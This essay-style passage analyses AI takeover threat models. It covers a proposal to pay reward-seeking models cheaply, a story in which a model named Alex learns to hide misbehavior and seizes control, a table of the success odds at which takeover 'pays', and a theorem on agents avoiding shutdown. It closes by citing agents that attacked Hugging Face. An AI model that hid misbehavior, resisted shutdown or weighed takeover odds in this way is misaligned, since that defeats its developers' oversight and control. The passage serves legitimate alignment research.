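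A reward-seeker's bounded aim is a high score, which developers can provide at almost no cost. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out which of a model's preferences are cheap to satisfy, and satisfy them as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. Reward is the main candidate, since some fitness-seekers may not care whether training changes the model that developers go on to use.

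The essay adapts a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about a powerful model named Alex. In the story, developers punish the misbehavior they notice, which teaches Alex to hide it better, until Alex takes control to secure its reward. In the essay's version, the developers learn that Alex would not give up a sure reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of getting 0. After each task, they compute a training update as if Alex had earned a reward of 1, but they keep using the model as it was before the update. Alex doesn't mind, because it wants the update and doesn't care what happens to the updated model. A small bonus for good work gives it a reason to keep trying.

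Alex then gains from a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. It needs about an 89% chance of success if it is 90% confident in them, but only about 50% if it is 50% confident. The developers' credibility therefore matters as much as the size of the payment, and a model has good reason to doubt people who control everything it learns.

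To find the right payment, the developers would have the model choose, on real tasks, between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the model was roughly indifferent. The essay reports two informal attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. The model chose a $50 donation to charity in one and declined to choose in the other, and both times it denied having preferences of this kind. This is little evidence either way, because a model that expected disapproval would give the same answers.

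Redwood Research also thinks the method might improve the quality of a model's work. A model that wants a high score may do poor safety research if nobody can check it. Once it has that score, it may be free to act on a wish to help. The essay concedes that the model might also become lazy, although developers could measure this before relying on the method.

As with Mallen's deployed influence-seeker, satisfying one motive can strengthen a worse one. If 90% of a model's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the easy part leaves the desire for power driving its behavior, though the model would still be unusually afraid of getting caught. The essay also accepts that satisfying a system's other motives won't restrain it if it is nearly certain it could take over. Its case is strongest for models that can't yet overpower their developers and whose main fault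 is wanting high scores.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach the opposite conclusion. They expect a capable agent that wants reward to take control of the reward's source. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which scores the agent cares about. The procedure for finding the right reward assumes that the model's wishes can be met separately on each task, while Cohen and his colleagues assume an agent that cares about its reward far into the future.

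Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 on each task and its developers give it full marks every time. Before each task, there is a 0.1% chance that they retire it for good, after which it earns nothing. A successful takeover would guarantee full marks on every task the agent cares about, and a failed one would earn nothing.

| Number of tasks the agent cares about | Average total if it cooperates | Chance of success at which a takeover pays |
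|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

The cap on each score is the same in every row. An agent that cares only about the present task has almost nothing to gain from a takeover, while an agent that cares about a million tasks would attempt one even with a very small chance of success. The developers could make cooperation more attractive by making retirement less likely, or by promising to keep awarding scores afterward, if the agent would value those scores and believed the promise. They could not do this if the agent wanted its score to shape the model in use, a motive that Redwood Research lists as hard to satisfy.

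Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, found a similar dependence in a theorem about shutdown. They suppose that an agent acquires a random goal from all those consistent with its behavior in training. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or continue to other situations, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Shutting down earns its reward once, while a situation the agent can revisit earns its reward on every visit. If there are $n$ such situations, each with discounted visits that add up to more than one, at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals favor avoiding shutdown.

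Suppose the agent can reach such a situation in five steps and then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.5, all its future visits together count as only 0.125 of a visit, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9, they count as about 6.6 visits, and if there are nine situations like this, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under at least 90% of the goals. The rewards for individual situations are finite in both cases. The theorem assumes that training picks a goal at random, which Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge is a strong assumption. The proof also requires that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any situation it saw in training.

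Training that scores each task separately does little to determine how far ahead an agent's goals extend. If actions on one task can't affect the next, an agent that wants the highest score on the current task and one that wants the highest total over its lifetime behave the same way and earn the same reward. Redwood Research also warns that a short-sighted preference may not stay short-sighted over a long deployment. Even if it does, the agent can do harm within a single task, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.
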